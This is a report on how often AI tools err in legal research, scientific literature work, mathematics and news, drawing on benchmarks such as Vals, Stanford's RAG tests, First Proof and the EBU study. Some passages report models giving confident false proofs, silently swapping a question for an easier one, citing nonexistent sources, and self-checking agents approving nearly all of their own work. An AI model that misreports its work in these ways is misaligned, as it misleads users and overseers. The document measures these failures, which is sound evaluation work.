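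At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and form 10%. The graders' marks were averaged, and a third person checked any zero.

The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the products scored 78% to 81% and the lawyers 71%. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, the same as the average of the three legal products, but it scored six points lower than they did for its sources. The exception was questions that needed very recent guidance, where ChatGPT could search the open web and the legal products often kept to their own databases.

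The lawyers and the AI products scored very differently on some questions. One question was whether a California provision allows rescission or treble damages "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers understood that this was about securities and got full marks. The AI products scored between 3% and 80% because they took it for a real estate question, missed the right provisions, or both. The products scored 80% to 100% on whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits. The lawyers scored 18% on that question, mainly because they left out the exceptions.

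The second example helps explain the lawyers' lower average. Vals found that the lawyers received more partial marks and fewer zeros than the AI products, and it thinks their short answers often omitted something in the reference answer. Because a zero means an answer was substantively wrong or missing, the lawyers may have given fewer wrong answers than the products that outscored them.

Vals reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points on the questions where they did better. These margins would put AI about 21 points ahead overall (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the actual lead was between five and nine points. Vals may have compared the lawyers with the best product on each question, which a user can't identify in advance.

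The test also left out much of what lawyers do with research. It allowed no follow-up questions, and most prompts named the body of law to search. Tara Waters, who worked on the study, told Artificial Lawyer in *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) that the study did not cover research for court filings, where public chatbots have caused the most trouble. The article also noted that the lawyers had no supervising partner telling them to keep looking.

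### Why 80% accuracy does not mean one error in five

Graders gave each answer 0, 1, 2 or 3 points for accuracy. An answer with no factual errors and only minor omissions got 3. An answer that reached the right conclusion but had a small error, or left something out, got 2. If the problems were serious enough to make the answer unreliable, it got 1. An average of 80% means 2.4 points out of 3, and very different sets of answers can produce it:

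| Marks for 100 answers from one grader | Average | Answers below full marks |
|---|---|---|
| 80 score 3, 20 score 0 | 80% | 20 |
| 60 score 3, 20 score 2, 20 score 1 | 80% | 40 |
| 40 score 3, 60 score 2 | 80% | 60 |

With one grader, between 20% and 60% of the answers could fall short of full marks. Averaging two graders' scores raises the upper limit, because an answer that gets 3 from one and 2 from the other loses only a sixth of the credit.

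Even counting the answers below full marks would not give an error rate, because the 2-point mark covers both an answer with a small mistake and an answer that is true but incomplete. Magesh and colleagues would have called the first a hallucination and the second correct. A zero can also mean the software failed to respond, which happened four times with Counsel Stack and three times with Midpage. The 80% figure therefore does not show that these tools make fewer errors than the Westlaw and Lexis products of 2024, which hallucinated on 33% and 17% of Stanford's questions.

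### Testing by consent

For both reports, Vals tested a product only if its maker agreed, and let the maker withdraw it at any time before publication. The October report therefore left out Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and vLex, which LawSites described as the three largest AI legal research platforms. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis told LawSites that they had not opted in, but gave no reason. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew, and said that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools.

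Artificial Lawyer reported that at least one "big player" had taken the test and then decided against publishing its results. One possible reason it suggested is that products change in the three months between testing and publication, though this affected every participant equally. Another is that a well-known company has more to lose from finishing even one point behind a start-up.

Letting companies withdraw their results can make the published scores look better than the market as a whole, even though each score is correct. Suppose four products score 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% for accuracy, and the makers of the weaker two withdraw. The published average is then 85%, while the average for all four is 75%. The comparison with lawyers is also uneven, because a company could withdraw a poor result but the lawyers' score stayed in.

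Outsiders can't tell how large this effect was. A company might withdraw for reasons unrelated to its score, and LexisNexis did upgrade in early 2025. But the withdrawals removed useful evidence. In the February report, Harvey dropped out of EDGAR research, so the only AI result for that task was Oliver's 55.2%, compared with 70.1% for the lawyers.

The rule also has advantages. Vendors gave Vals direct access through their programming interfaces (with one exception) and checked that the connections worked, whereas the Stanford team had to paste in each question by hand. Consent also makes it much harder for a vendor to complain that the researchers tested the wrong product. Rayan Krishnan of Vals told Artificial Lawyer that getting everyone involved had been like a "diplomatic mission". Even Thomson Reuters, which had refused Stanford access to its Westlaw tool, entered CoCounsel in the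 February study.

Vals AI discloses in both reports that it has a customer relationship with "one or more of the participants", but does not name them, so readers can't check whether its customers did better than the others. Blind grading by outside lawyers and librarians limits how much this relationship could have affected the October scores, but gives less protection against influence on the design of the test. Participants also gain a marketing advantage. Alexi, which scored 77% overall, advertised its result by saying, "In a year when many chose not to be tested, Alexi did and excelled."

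### Westlaw and Lexis again, without consent

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the missing companies' products. The Stanford team studied tools that survey the law of all fifty states at once, which Westlaw and Lexis advertise as saving days or weeks of work. They used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state can deduct food stamp overpayments from unemployment benefits. The answer key came from an annual survey that takes US Department of Labor attorneys more than six months to compile.

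Lexis+ AI answered 64% of the questions correctly and Westlaw AI 58%. The researchers calculated that answering yes to every question would have scored 50%. Westlaw AI found 91% of the state laws in the answer key, but only half of its yes answers were right. Lexis+ AI's yes answers were right 69% of the time, but it found only 29% of the laws.

STARA, a research tool that some of the same team had built, scored 83%. When the researchers checked its apparent errors by hand, they found gaps in the government's answer key. According to the key, 181 of STARA's yes answers were wrong, but in 135 of those cases the law existed and the attorneys had missed it. Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy to 92%.

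The researchers made the full correction only for their own tool, because checking the commercial tools' errors would have taken too long. Its 92% is therefore not comparable with the commercial tools' 58% and 64%. A smaller check suggests that the full correction would not have closed the gap. On three sample questions, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives turned out to be right. At that rate, checking all 596 would add about four points to Westlaw's score. Lexis+ AI could lose points, because it had answered no in at least 38 of the 135 cases where the attorneys had missed a law.

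Two product features also affected the results. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to leave out most of the background they had given the other systems, though Westlaw's customers face the same limit. Lexis+ AI's answers depended on how many states the user selected. When the researchers asked 24 of the questions for three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

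The results apply to these survey features and one area of law. They don't give an error rate for the companies' main research assistants, which Thomson Reuters' *AI legal research comparison for small law firms* lists under their newer names, CoCounsel Legal and Lexis+ with Protégé.

Law librarians have compared the main assistants, but on far fewer questions. LawSites' *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025) reported on three librarians who asked Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and Vincent AI three questions. All three tools gave the correct deadline for a type of federal appeal. Their answers differed on whether employees can sue under a new California law on leave after reproductive loss. Lexis and Westlaw found no such right, while Vincent found one, using a regulation that the others had missed. Mark Gediman, one of the librarians, did not think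 this proved either answer wrong.

On the third question, all three tools gave the right standard for appealing a decision on class certification in California. But Lexis+ AI left out the requirement to appeal a denial immediately, which the librarian testing it thought was important. A grader who checked only whether the answer was true would have passed it. Three questions are too few to measure an error rate, and the librarians did not claim one. The University of Michigan Law Library's *Winter 2025* (2025) training session compared Lexis, Westlaw and Bloomberg Law in a similar way.

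### Tests of models and purpose-built systems

Academic researchers can avoid the problem of access by building their own systems, as Das and colleagues did for their August 2026 study. They tested eight systems on 149 questions about the GDPR and 168 French-language questions about Luxembourg's civil code. Depending on the system and the law, between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support.

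They then tested six of the eight systems on 142 new questions written by an outside legal expert, half on each law. The table shows, for each pairing of search method and language model, the percentage of answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim.

| System | GDPR, original | GDPR, new | Civil code, original | Civil code, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1 | 22.5 | 8.3 | 33.8 |
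| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2 | 18.3 | 22.0 | 25.4 |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9 | 18.3 | 15.5 | 9.9 |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| BM25 + Llama 3 8B | 29.5 | 42.3 | 45.8 | 40.8 |
| E5 + Llama 3 8B | 48.3 | 25.4 | 32.1 | 33.8 |

The researchers conclude that the ranking of the systems was consistent across the two sets. This is true of Llama 3, a small open model, which generally did worst. It fits GPT-5 with the BM25 keyword search less well, because that system had the lowest rate on the original civil code questions but was level with one of the Llama systems on the new ones.

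On the new GDPR questions, all six systems had their highest error rate when the question contained a false premise. One such question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit assessments to a public registry, which it does not require. The commercial tools in Stanford's 2024 test did better on questions of this kind, helped by lenient grading. Das and colleagues say experts still need to review their hallucination labels, so their rates are less certain than reporting them to one decimal place suggests.

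In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) tested GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, without search, on 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams. Each model answered every question once with no help, once with sample answers, and once with sample answers plus the relevant statutes. Seven legal experts, one for each subject, graded the 189 answers. The average score was 25.6 out of 100, barely above the 25 that means automatic failure in the real exam.

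A law graduate then checked every mention of a law or precedent in the answers and found that 14.8% of the 2,575 mentions of laws and 66.9% of the 441 mentions of precedents were false. False mentions included misquotations of real sources as well as fabricated sources. About 80% of them came from o3, partly because it cited far more sources than the other models. But o3 also scored higher than GPT-4o, which cited little and had a lower rate of false mentions, so a low rate did not guarantee a good answer. Supplying the statutes lowered the rate for every model, and the rate for Claude 3 Opus fell to 5.1%.

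Both studies appeared in 2026 but tested older models, so their rates are a poor guide to how a current model would score. The rates are still evidence about how legal errors arise.

### Have error rates fallen?

In the two Stanford studies, Lexis+ AI's accuracy was 65% in 2024 and 64% in 2026, while Westlaw's was 42% and then 58%. These scores aren't comparable between years because the tests were different. In the first study, a tool had to write a correct answer and cite a source that supported it, while in the second it could get half the questions right by always saying yes. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, also criticizes the field for having few studies, which measure different tasks and each cover particular tools at one point in time.

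To measure a trend, researchers must put the same questions to successive versions of a product and grade the answers the same way. The Australian law firm Allens (2025) repeats its questions every year, with 23 senior lawyers marking the answers. But it tests general chatbots, and its 2025 test left out Harvey, CoCounsel and Lexis+ AI.

Tests of the underlying models show improvement. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports the best scores on two of them. On *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test for research agents, the share of tasks on which the leading system met every requirement rose from 48% in July 2026 to 55% in October. On Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, the share rose from about 7% in May to 25% in October. Part of the Harvey increase may come from a change in the test, since the May figure dates from the benchmark's launch and Vals AI (2026)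 now runs it on a held-out set of tasks.

These all-or-nothing scores are far lower than scores that give partial credit. According to *Parthenon Law* (2026), a typical task in Harvey's benchmark has 57 criteria. In June the best plain model met about 83% of individual criteria, while even the leading systems completed few tasks in full. If failures were independent, a system would need to pass each criterion about 97.6% of the time to complete a quarter of such tasks. A missed criterion may be an omission, so neither kind of score is an error rate.

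A better model also doesn't improve every product by the same amount. *Parthenon Law* kept the model fixed and changed the software around it. The share of Harvey's tasks completed in full rose from 3.8% to 11.0% for GPT-5.5, but only from 11.8% to 12.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Vals AI's more recent legal tests also cover models rather than the products lawyers buy. In its *Immigration Bench* (2026), the best model scored 75% on 262 questions written by experts.

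The models available to commercial legal tools have improved since 2024, so the tools probably have too, but no published test measures by how much. They still make errors. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes an April 2026 ruling in which a federal appeals court found false quotations in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, though the cases cited were real. Magesh and colleagues could still run their unpublished questions on the current products, after updating the answers where the law has changed.

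## How often do AI tools for scientific research err?

AI tools for scientific research make several kinds of error, and outside researchers have measured some much better than others. In a March 2026 test, three chatbots working without web search invented 28% of the references they supplied. A 2025 audit of tools that search the web found that 20% to 60% of citations were inaccurate, depending on the tool. Elicit, an assistant for finding and summarising papers, missed about 60% of the relevant studies in another 2025 test. Experts graded successive models on research mathematics during 2026, and in October OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed to answer three out of ten questions correctly. These rates cannot be used to rank the tools because they are shares of different totals: references, citations, relevant studies and questions.

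### References that do not exist

*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 in March. The researchers asked each model for exactly ten recent papers on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the treatment of life-threatening brain injuries and illnesses. They switched off web search and told the models not to invent anything. Two specialists then looked up all 300 references without knowing which model had produced each one.

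| Model | References with any error | References entirely fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |
| All three | 55% | 28% |

Seifi and Seyfi call every faulty reference a hallucination, even one with a mistyped page number. Their 55% "hallucination rate" is therefore nearly twice the share of references that do not exist.

The errors also clustered by topic. Grok-4 invented none of its ten references on dangerous pressure inside the skull, but nine of its ten on monitoring the brain. Because the 300 references came from only 30 conversations, the rates are less certain than 300 independent references would make them. Once the researchers allowed for this, the gap between Grok-4's 50% and GPT-5.3's 27% was no longer statistically significant.

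Seifi and Seyfi used the ordinary paid websites to reflect how clinicians work. But they turned search off, which a clinician looking for papers has little reason to do, so the test mostly measured what the models could recall from training. They also asked for exactly ten references, even if a model could reliably recall only six.

In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six short literature reviews, two on each of three mental disorders. Of its 176 citations, 35 (19.9%) were fabricated, and the rate varied by disorder. Another 64 pointed to real works but contained errors, most often in the DOI, the permanent identifier that links to a paper. The abstract describes nearly two-thirds of the citations as fabricated or inaccurate, but these counts give 56% (99 of 176).

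GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its citations on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Linardon and colleagues chose these disorders because researchers have studied depression far more than the other two. They suggest that models fabricate more citations on obscure topics because their training data includes less text about them. The results fit that explanation, though two reviews per disorder is a small sample.

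A fabricated citation can have a working link. GPT-4o attached DOIs to 33 of its fabricated citations, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. To catch these, a reader has to open the link and compare the article's title and authors with those in the citation.

These rates don't show whether models are improving, because the tests covered different subjects. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18% on 42 topics from many disciplines. In the 2026 test, the rates were 20% for GPT-4o and 27% for GPT-5.3, but that test stayed within one hospital specialty, where the models may have had much less material to draw on.

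### Real papers that do not support the claim

A tool with web search can link to a real paper, but that paper may not support the sentence that cites it. This is the scientific version of a misgrounded answer. In medicine, a test called SourceCheckup compared the statements in chatbots' answers with the sources they cited. According to the summary in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a valid link did not guarantee that the source fully supported the statement, even when the model retrieved documents before answering.

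In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the citations of AI search engines and "deep research" tools, which consult many sources and write a long report. They split each answer into separate statements, then recorded which sources each statement cited and which sources supported it. Citation accuracy, the share of citations that lead to a source supporting the statement, ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems they tested.

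The table of support also shows which statements none of the listed sources backs up. These are more serious than misplaced citations, because a reader who checks the whole list will still find no evidence for them. Deep research tools could cite sources thoroughly and still leave large fractions of their statements unsupported. They also tended to argue one side of debated questions. Measuring citation accuracy would not detect this, since every sentence in a one-sided report can have a good source.

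The audit covers tools from 2025, so its range is a weak guide to current versions. Its authors work at Salesforce and Microsoft, which sell AI products, so the audit is less independent than a university study. However, a developer would have more reason to hide poor results than to publish them.

### Studies that the tool misses

A literature review may cite only real papers, describe each one correctly and still mislead because it leaves out most of the evidence. Researchers who test literature searches therefore use two measures:

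Sensitivity = relevant studies found / all relevant studies × 100

Precision = relevant studies found / all studies returned × 100

A search with high sensitivity usually has low precision, as *Identifying systematic reviews of the adverse effects of health care interventions* notes, because a broader search also retrieves more irrelevant papers. The surveys of state laws showed the same trade-off: Westlaw AI found far more of the laws than Lexis+ AI, but a smaller share of its positive answers were correct.

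Lau and Golder (2025) tested Elicit in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*. Elicit's maker says the tool can speed up a systematic review, which aims to find all the research on a question, by up to 80% without compromising accuracy. In February and March 2025, Lau and Golder gave the paid version, Elicit Pro, the questions behind four recent reviews and compared its results with the studies the reviewers had included. When Elicit found a study the reviewers had not included, Lau and Golder asked them whether it belonged in the review.

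The review of vaping harms included 56 studies, and Elicit found two more that qualified, for a total of 58. Elicit accepted 38 studies, 16 of which were relevant, so its sensitivity was 27.6% (16/58) and its precision was 42.1% (16/38).

| Review | Elicit's sensitivity | Original search's sensitivity | Elicit's precision | Original search's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping harms | 27.6% | 96.6% | 42.1% | 14.7% |
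| Physical activity | 25.5% | 98.0% | 43.3% | 1.0% |
| Fertility treatment | 69.2% | 92.3% | 46.2% | 13.8% |
| Breast reconstruction | 35.6% | 91.1% | 35.6% | 0.7% |
| Average | 39.5% | 94.5% | 41.8% | 7.6% |

The precision columns give Elicit an unfair advantage because they use its results after automatic screening but the original searches' results before any human screening. Elicit first picks the 500 records it ranks as most relevant. Precision among those 500 was between 4.8% and 8.0%, with an average of about 6%, slightly below that of the conventional searches.

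Elicit missed 125 relevant studies across the four reviews. Of these, 91 never reached the screening stage because they were not among its 500 records, although 76 of the 91 were in Semantic Scholar, the database it searches. Elicit found the other 34 but screened them out. It rejected one study that met every criterion because the study's score of 4.8 was not above the cut-off of 4.8.

The conventional searches look slightly better than they were, because the totals include only studies that at least one of the two methods found. Elicit also found 11 qualifying studies that the original reviewers had missed. Lau and Golder conclude that Elicit is a useful addition to a conventional search but can't replace one, and they note that the product keeps improving. The scoping review *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* similarly reports that language models can write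 search queries but can't yet run the search or screening alone reliably enough for a systematic review.

### Wrong facts from the right paper

A tool can also find the right paper but take the wrong fact from it, such as the number of patients or the size of an effect. To measure this, a grader would compare each extracted value with the paper and divide the number of wrong values by the total number extracted. Missing values need a separate count, for the same reason that refusals do.

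Lau and Golder did not test Elicit's data extraction, but some of its screening decisions depended on simple facts about each paper. The physical activity review covered only studies published since 2015. The researchers gave Elicit this rule, but nine of the 30 studies it accepted were older. It also rejected three relevant studies partly because of uncertainty about their publication dates. Publication dates are among the easiest facts to check, so these mistakes suggest Elicit may also get harder facts wrong, though they do not show how often.

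Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes models that cite a published mathematical result and "pretend it's stronger than it is". A reader who checks only that the result exists will miss the error, and any conclusion that relies on the overstated version may be false.

### Agents that do the research themselves

Research agents can make all of these errors, and new ones at each stage of their work. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) describes four stages in the first version of the AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. The system proposes an idea, writes and runs the code for an experiment, analyses the results and drafts a paper. A bug in the experiment can produce a false result that the paper reports accurately and with real references.

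When Sakana announced its AI Scientist in autumn 2024, it promised to "automate the entire research lifecycle" for about $15 per paper. Beel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, argue that most readers of the company's material would think the system was fully functional. They describe the results as "mixed" in the subtitle of their evaluation.

Grading an agent's paper takes much longer than grading a list of references. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* compares four paper-writing systems by having several AI models review their output. These reviews are easy to repeat often, but their scores are not error rates. A person or model that sees only the finished manuscript can't tell whether the code did what the text describes.

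*Kosmos* (2025), which presents a research agent of the same name, describes a check in which human experts marked a sample of the agent's statements as supported, refuted or unsure. The sample covered data analysis, literature review and interpretation. An expert can rerun a calculation or look up a paper, but has to judge an interpretation. If an expert was unsure because a statement was malformed or lacked information, the evaluators clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. This makes the grades more definite, but an ordinary reader of the agent's report sees the statement without the clarification. The check appears in the developers' own paper, so it is not an independent measurement.

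A system that approves its own work can miss most of its errors. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Ansatz, a system in which several AI workers propose steps towards a proof and a separate model checks them. In one experiment, the researchers removed the checker and let the workers review their own submissions. The workers rejected 3 of 831 (0.4%). A fresh model then reviewed 206 of the accepted submissions and rejected 20 (9.7%). The researchers chose some of the 206 deliberately, so 9.7% is not an estimate for the whole set. One of the 20 rejections changed a problem's status from solved to unsolved.

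### Ten unpublished questions

The best outside evidence about agents and models that do research comes from First Proof, a project that eleven mathematicians started in February 2026. They collected ten questions from their own work that they had solved but not published, so that a model could not look up the answers. They posted the questions with encrypted solutions in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) and gave anyone a week to try them. They took no funding for the project and did not work for AI companies during it.

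Before the release, the team tried the questions on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reports that, between them, the models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. The only clear admission of failure came from ChatGPT, which said that it could not answer the sixth question and offered a smaller result instead. Gemini claimed to have a proof for that question, but its argument became vague where it needed to finish.

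The mathematicians' comments show the same kinds of error that literature assistants make:

- On the first question, ChatGPT said that a note on the website of the question's author, Martin Hairer, contained a detailed proof. The note contains only a very short sketch.
- On the fifth, some attempts cited lemmas (minor theorems) that did not exist, and one invented an entire paper.
- On the third, the models often replaced the question with a related one that other mathematicians had already solved.
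- On the tenth, the best answer was correct and more efficient than the human solution, but it did not credit the earlier paper that contained its main idea.

OpenAI and Google did better with their own systems. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and at first believed that six of its answers were probably right. After the official solutions appeared, it conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the answer to the second question was wrong, which left at least five likely to be correct. Google's agent Aletheia appeared to solve six, though experts disagreed about one. Across both companies' results, Scientific American counts eight problems that AI solved at least partly.

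OpenAI's five can't be compared directly with the two from the public models, because its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy and, for some problems, chose the best of several attempts. The company acknowledged that the process was "not as clean as we would like" for a controlled evaluation. Google said that its system had no human help, but the organisers could not confirm this.

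The answers were hard to check. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that the models had produced perhaps eight solutions along with "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The mistakes often lay deep inside a tedious calculation. The Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that the team found some solutions nearly impossible to vet and changed the design for the next round.

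### Formal grading by experts

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three "harnesses", programs that call public models many times and check their work. For this June 2026 round, the organisers ran every system themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human input. At least two of the 30 specialists recruited as referees graded each of the 39 solutions, without knowing which system had written it.

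A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Some referees were unsure where minor revisions ended and major ones began, so the organisers told them to fail a solution if they would need to check a specialist's correction of the error. A correct proof passed even if it was badly written or poorly cited its sources.

At least one system gave a passing answer to seven of the ten problems. A user who picked one system in advance might have done worse. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, for example, solved five. The referees repeatedly saw answers that covered the routine steps in meticulous detail but skimmed over the hardest one. Some answers cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. Several solutions to the second problem borrowed phrases, terms and even labels from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it.

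The October round used ten new problems and five systems. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models behind each system, and Jiang and colleagues give the referees' scores, which run from −1 to 1. In the table, an average of 0.5 or more counts as correct, as it did for the organisers.

| System | Models used | Correct | Submitted but not correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
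| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and models from three companies | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The organisers introduced negative scores in this round so that a wrong proof would score worse than a blank. Only Siege, which Anthropic supplied, left any problems blank. Two of the five answers it submitted were faulty (40%), compared with three of GPT-6 Astra's ten (30%). With so few problems, neither the number nor the percentage of faulty answers is strong evidence of which system is more careful.

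The extra software did not always help. MerLean used the same OpenAI model as the plain Astra entry but solved three fewer problems. ProofCouncil solved two more than Astra, but its run cost $1,888 compared with Astra's $36, according to First Proof (2026). A mathematician with an ordinary subscription is therefore likely to see a failure rate closer to Astra's 30% than to ProofCouncil's 10%.

The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, so at least three of its seven correct proofs had inadequate citations. They judged ProofCouncil's citations adequate in seven of ten. First Proof describes this as a substantial improvement on earlier models.

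ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June. The two tests are closer to a repeated measurement than anything published for commercial legal tools, since the same organisation ran both with similar methods. But in October the problems were new, the organisers allowed human solutions of up to 12 pages instead of 8, and they scored the answers differently. Two extra problems out of ten could also be luck.

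First Proof takes unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems it tests. In the June round, such donations helped pay for writing problems and grading answers, including modest research funding for each referee. None of the money went to the organisers. Referees don't know which company's answer they are reading, so it is hard for them to favour a donor. The project also publishes their reports, the solutions and the systems' logs for others to check.

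Jiang and colleagues ran Ansatz on the same October problems, and its own checking model accepted proofs for nine. No expert has graded these proofs, and the researchers warn that their count is not comparable with ProofCouncil's. In their earlier run on the June problems, they counted ten passes, but one was only a partial result.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

Mathematicians can avoid much of this grading by asking for a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The person or model writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in code. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules, so no referee has to look for a faulty step. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that this takes trust in the model "out of the equation".

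Lean lets users insert placeholders for unproved steps and add their own assumptions, so Ansatz's developers also scan for both. A proof that passes these checks is correct for the statement written in the code, but someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the intended problem.

The second question in February's First Proof round asked whether a single mathematical object would work for every case of a certain kind. Some of the models' answers built a different object for each case, which is like showing that every lock has a key when the question was whether one key opens all the locks. This easier version was already well known, and some of the answers did not mention the change. If a model had translated the easier version into Lean, the kernel would have accepted a sound proof of it, but the original question would have remained unanswered.

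Jiang and colleagues therefore compare the formal statement with the original before the system searches for a proof. They look for added assumptions, omitted cases, weaker conclusions and changes in the objects the statement covers. Once the statement passes, the software locks it so that a model cannot weaken it later to make the proof easier. The comparison relies on judgement, and Jiang and colleagues caution that it covers the main statement but not every supporting lemma.

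Some formal statements take much longer to check than others. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed them four days later. One of the papers proves a new limit on where the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spread out, can equal zero. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard library, so a mathematician can check it quickly. A statement that relies on dozens of new definitions takes far longer, because an error in any of them can change its meaning.

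Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in these proofs matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which the reviewers consider normal for mathematics at this level.

Three withdrawals out of 372 would be an error rate below 1%, but it is too early to use that figure because mathematicians had only four days to read hundreds of papers. The total also leaves out most of the model's work, since OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. The release does not show how often the model produced a convincing but false proof for the other 3,600 or so.

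A test can include every attempt if it fixes the problems in advance and checks the proofs with Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. Five AI systems could each spend up to $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). Its 97% failure rate is not a hallucination rate, because Lean rejects false proofs before anyone can rely on them.

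## How are errors measured in news and medicine?

People still have to judge a summary of the news or a note about a patient, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. In one of the largest tests of AI assistants on the news, journalists found a significant problem in 45% of answers. When Ontario's government tested AI tools that write up medical consultations, all 20 products it approved made errors. Earlier, in 2021, an outside test found that a product hospitals used to predict sepsis did much worse than its developer had reported.

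### The broadcasters' test

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the news test with the BBC. According to their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The broadcasters worked in 14 languages and included Germany's ARD, Ukraine's Suspilne and NPR in the United States. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

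A team of 271 journalists graded the 2,709 answers. They called a problem significant if it had a material effect on the quality they were rating. For accuracy, that meant an error that could materially mislead the reader. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and a problem of any size in 81%.

The table gives the percentage of answers with a significant problem, partly calculated from the study's published counts.

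| Problem | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 36 | 37 | 76 | 30 | 45 |
| Sourcing | 24 | 15 | 72 | 15 | 31 |
| Facts, leaving out quotations | 20 | 18 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Missing context | 10 | 23 | 13 | 10 | 14 |
| Opinion presented as fact | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Quotations (of answers that had any) | 11 | 4 | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| Added opinion (of answers using the broadcaster's material) | 4 | 3 | 11 | 7 | 6 |

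Gemini had by far the highest overall rate of significant problems but the lowest rate of significant factual errors. Its main weakness was sourcing, since 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page, which the study counts as a significant problem. Magesh and colleagues would have classified a correct answer without citations as incomplete, not as a hallucination, so the study's overall rate of 45% is a much broader measure than their hallucination rate. Excluding Gemini lowers the overall rate to about 34%.

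Many of the factual errors were outdated information. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope about five weeks after his death, and Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. Perplexity made up two quotations about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham and altered a third.

Answers could mislead just as badly by leaving out context. ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. According to its source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%.

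### Did the assistants improve?

*Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (Elliott, 2025) describes the BBC's earlier test of the same four assistants, in December 2024. BBC journalists found significant problems in 51% of 362 answers. The later rate of 45% covers 22 broadcasters, so the comparable figure is the later rate for the BBC alone, which was 37% of 237 answers. Gemini's rate fell from more than 60% (Tobitt, 2025, *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*) to about half.

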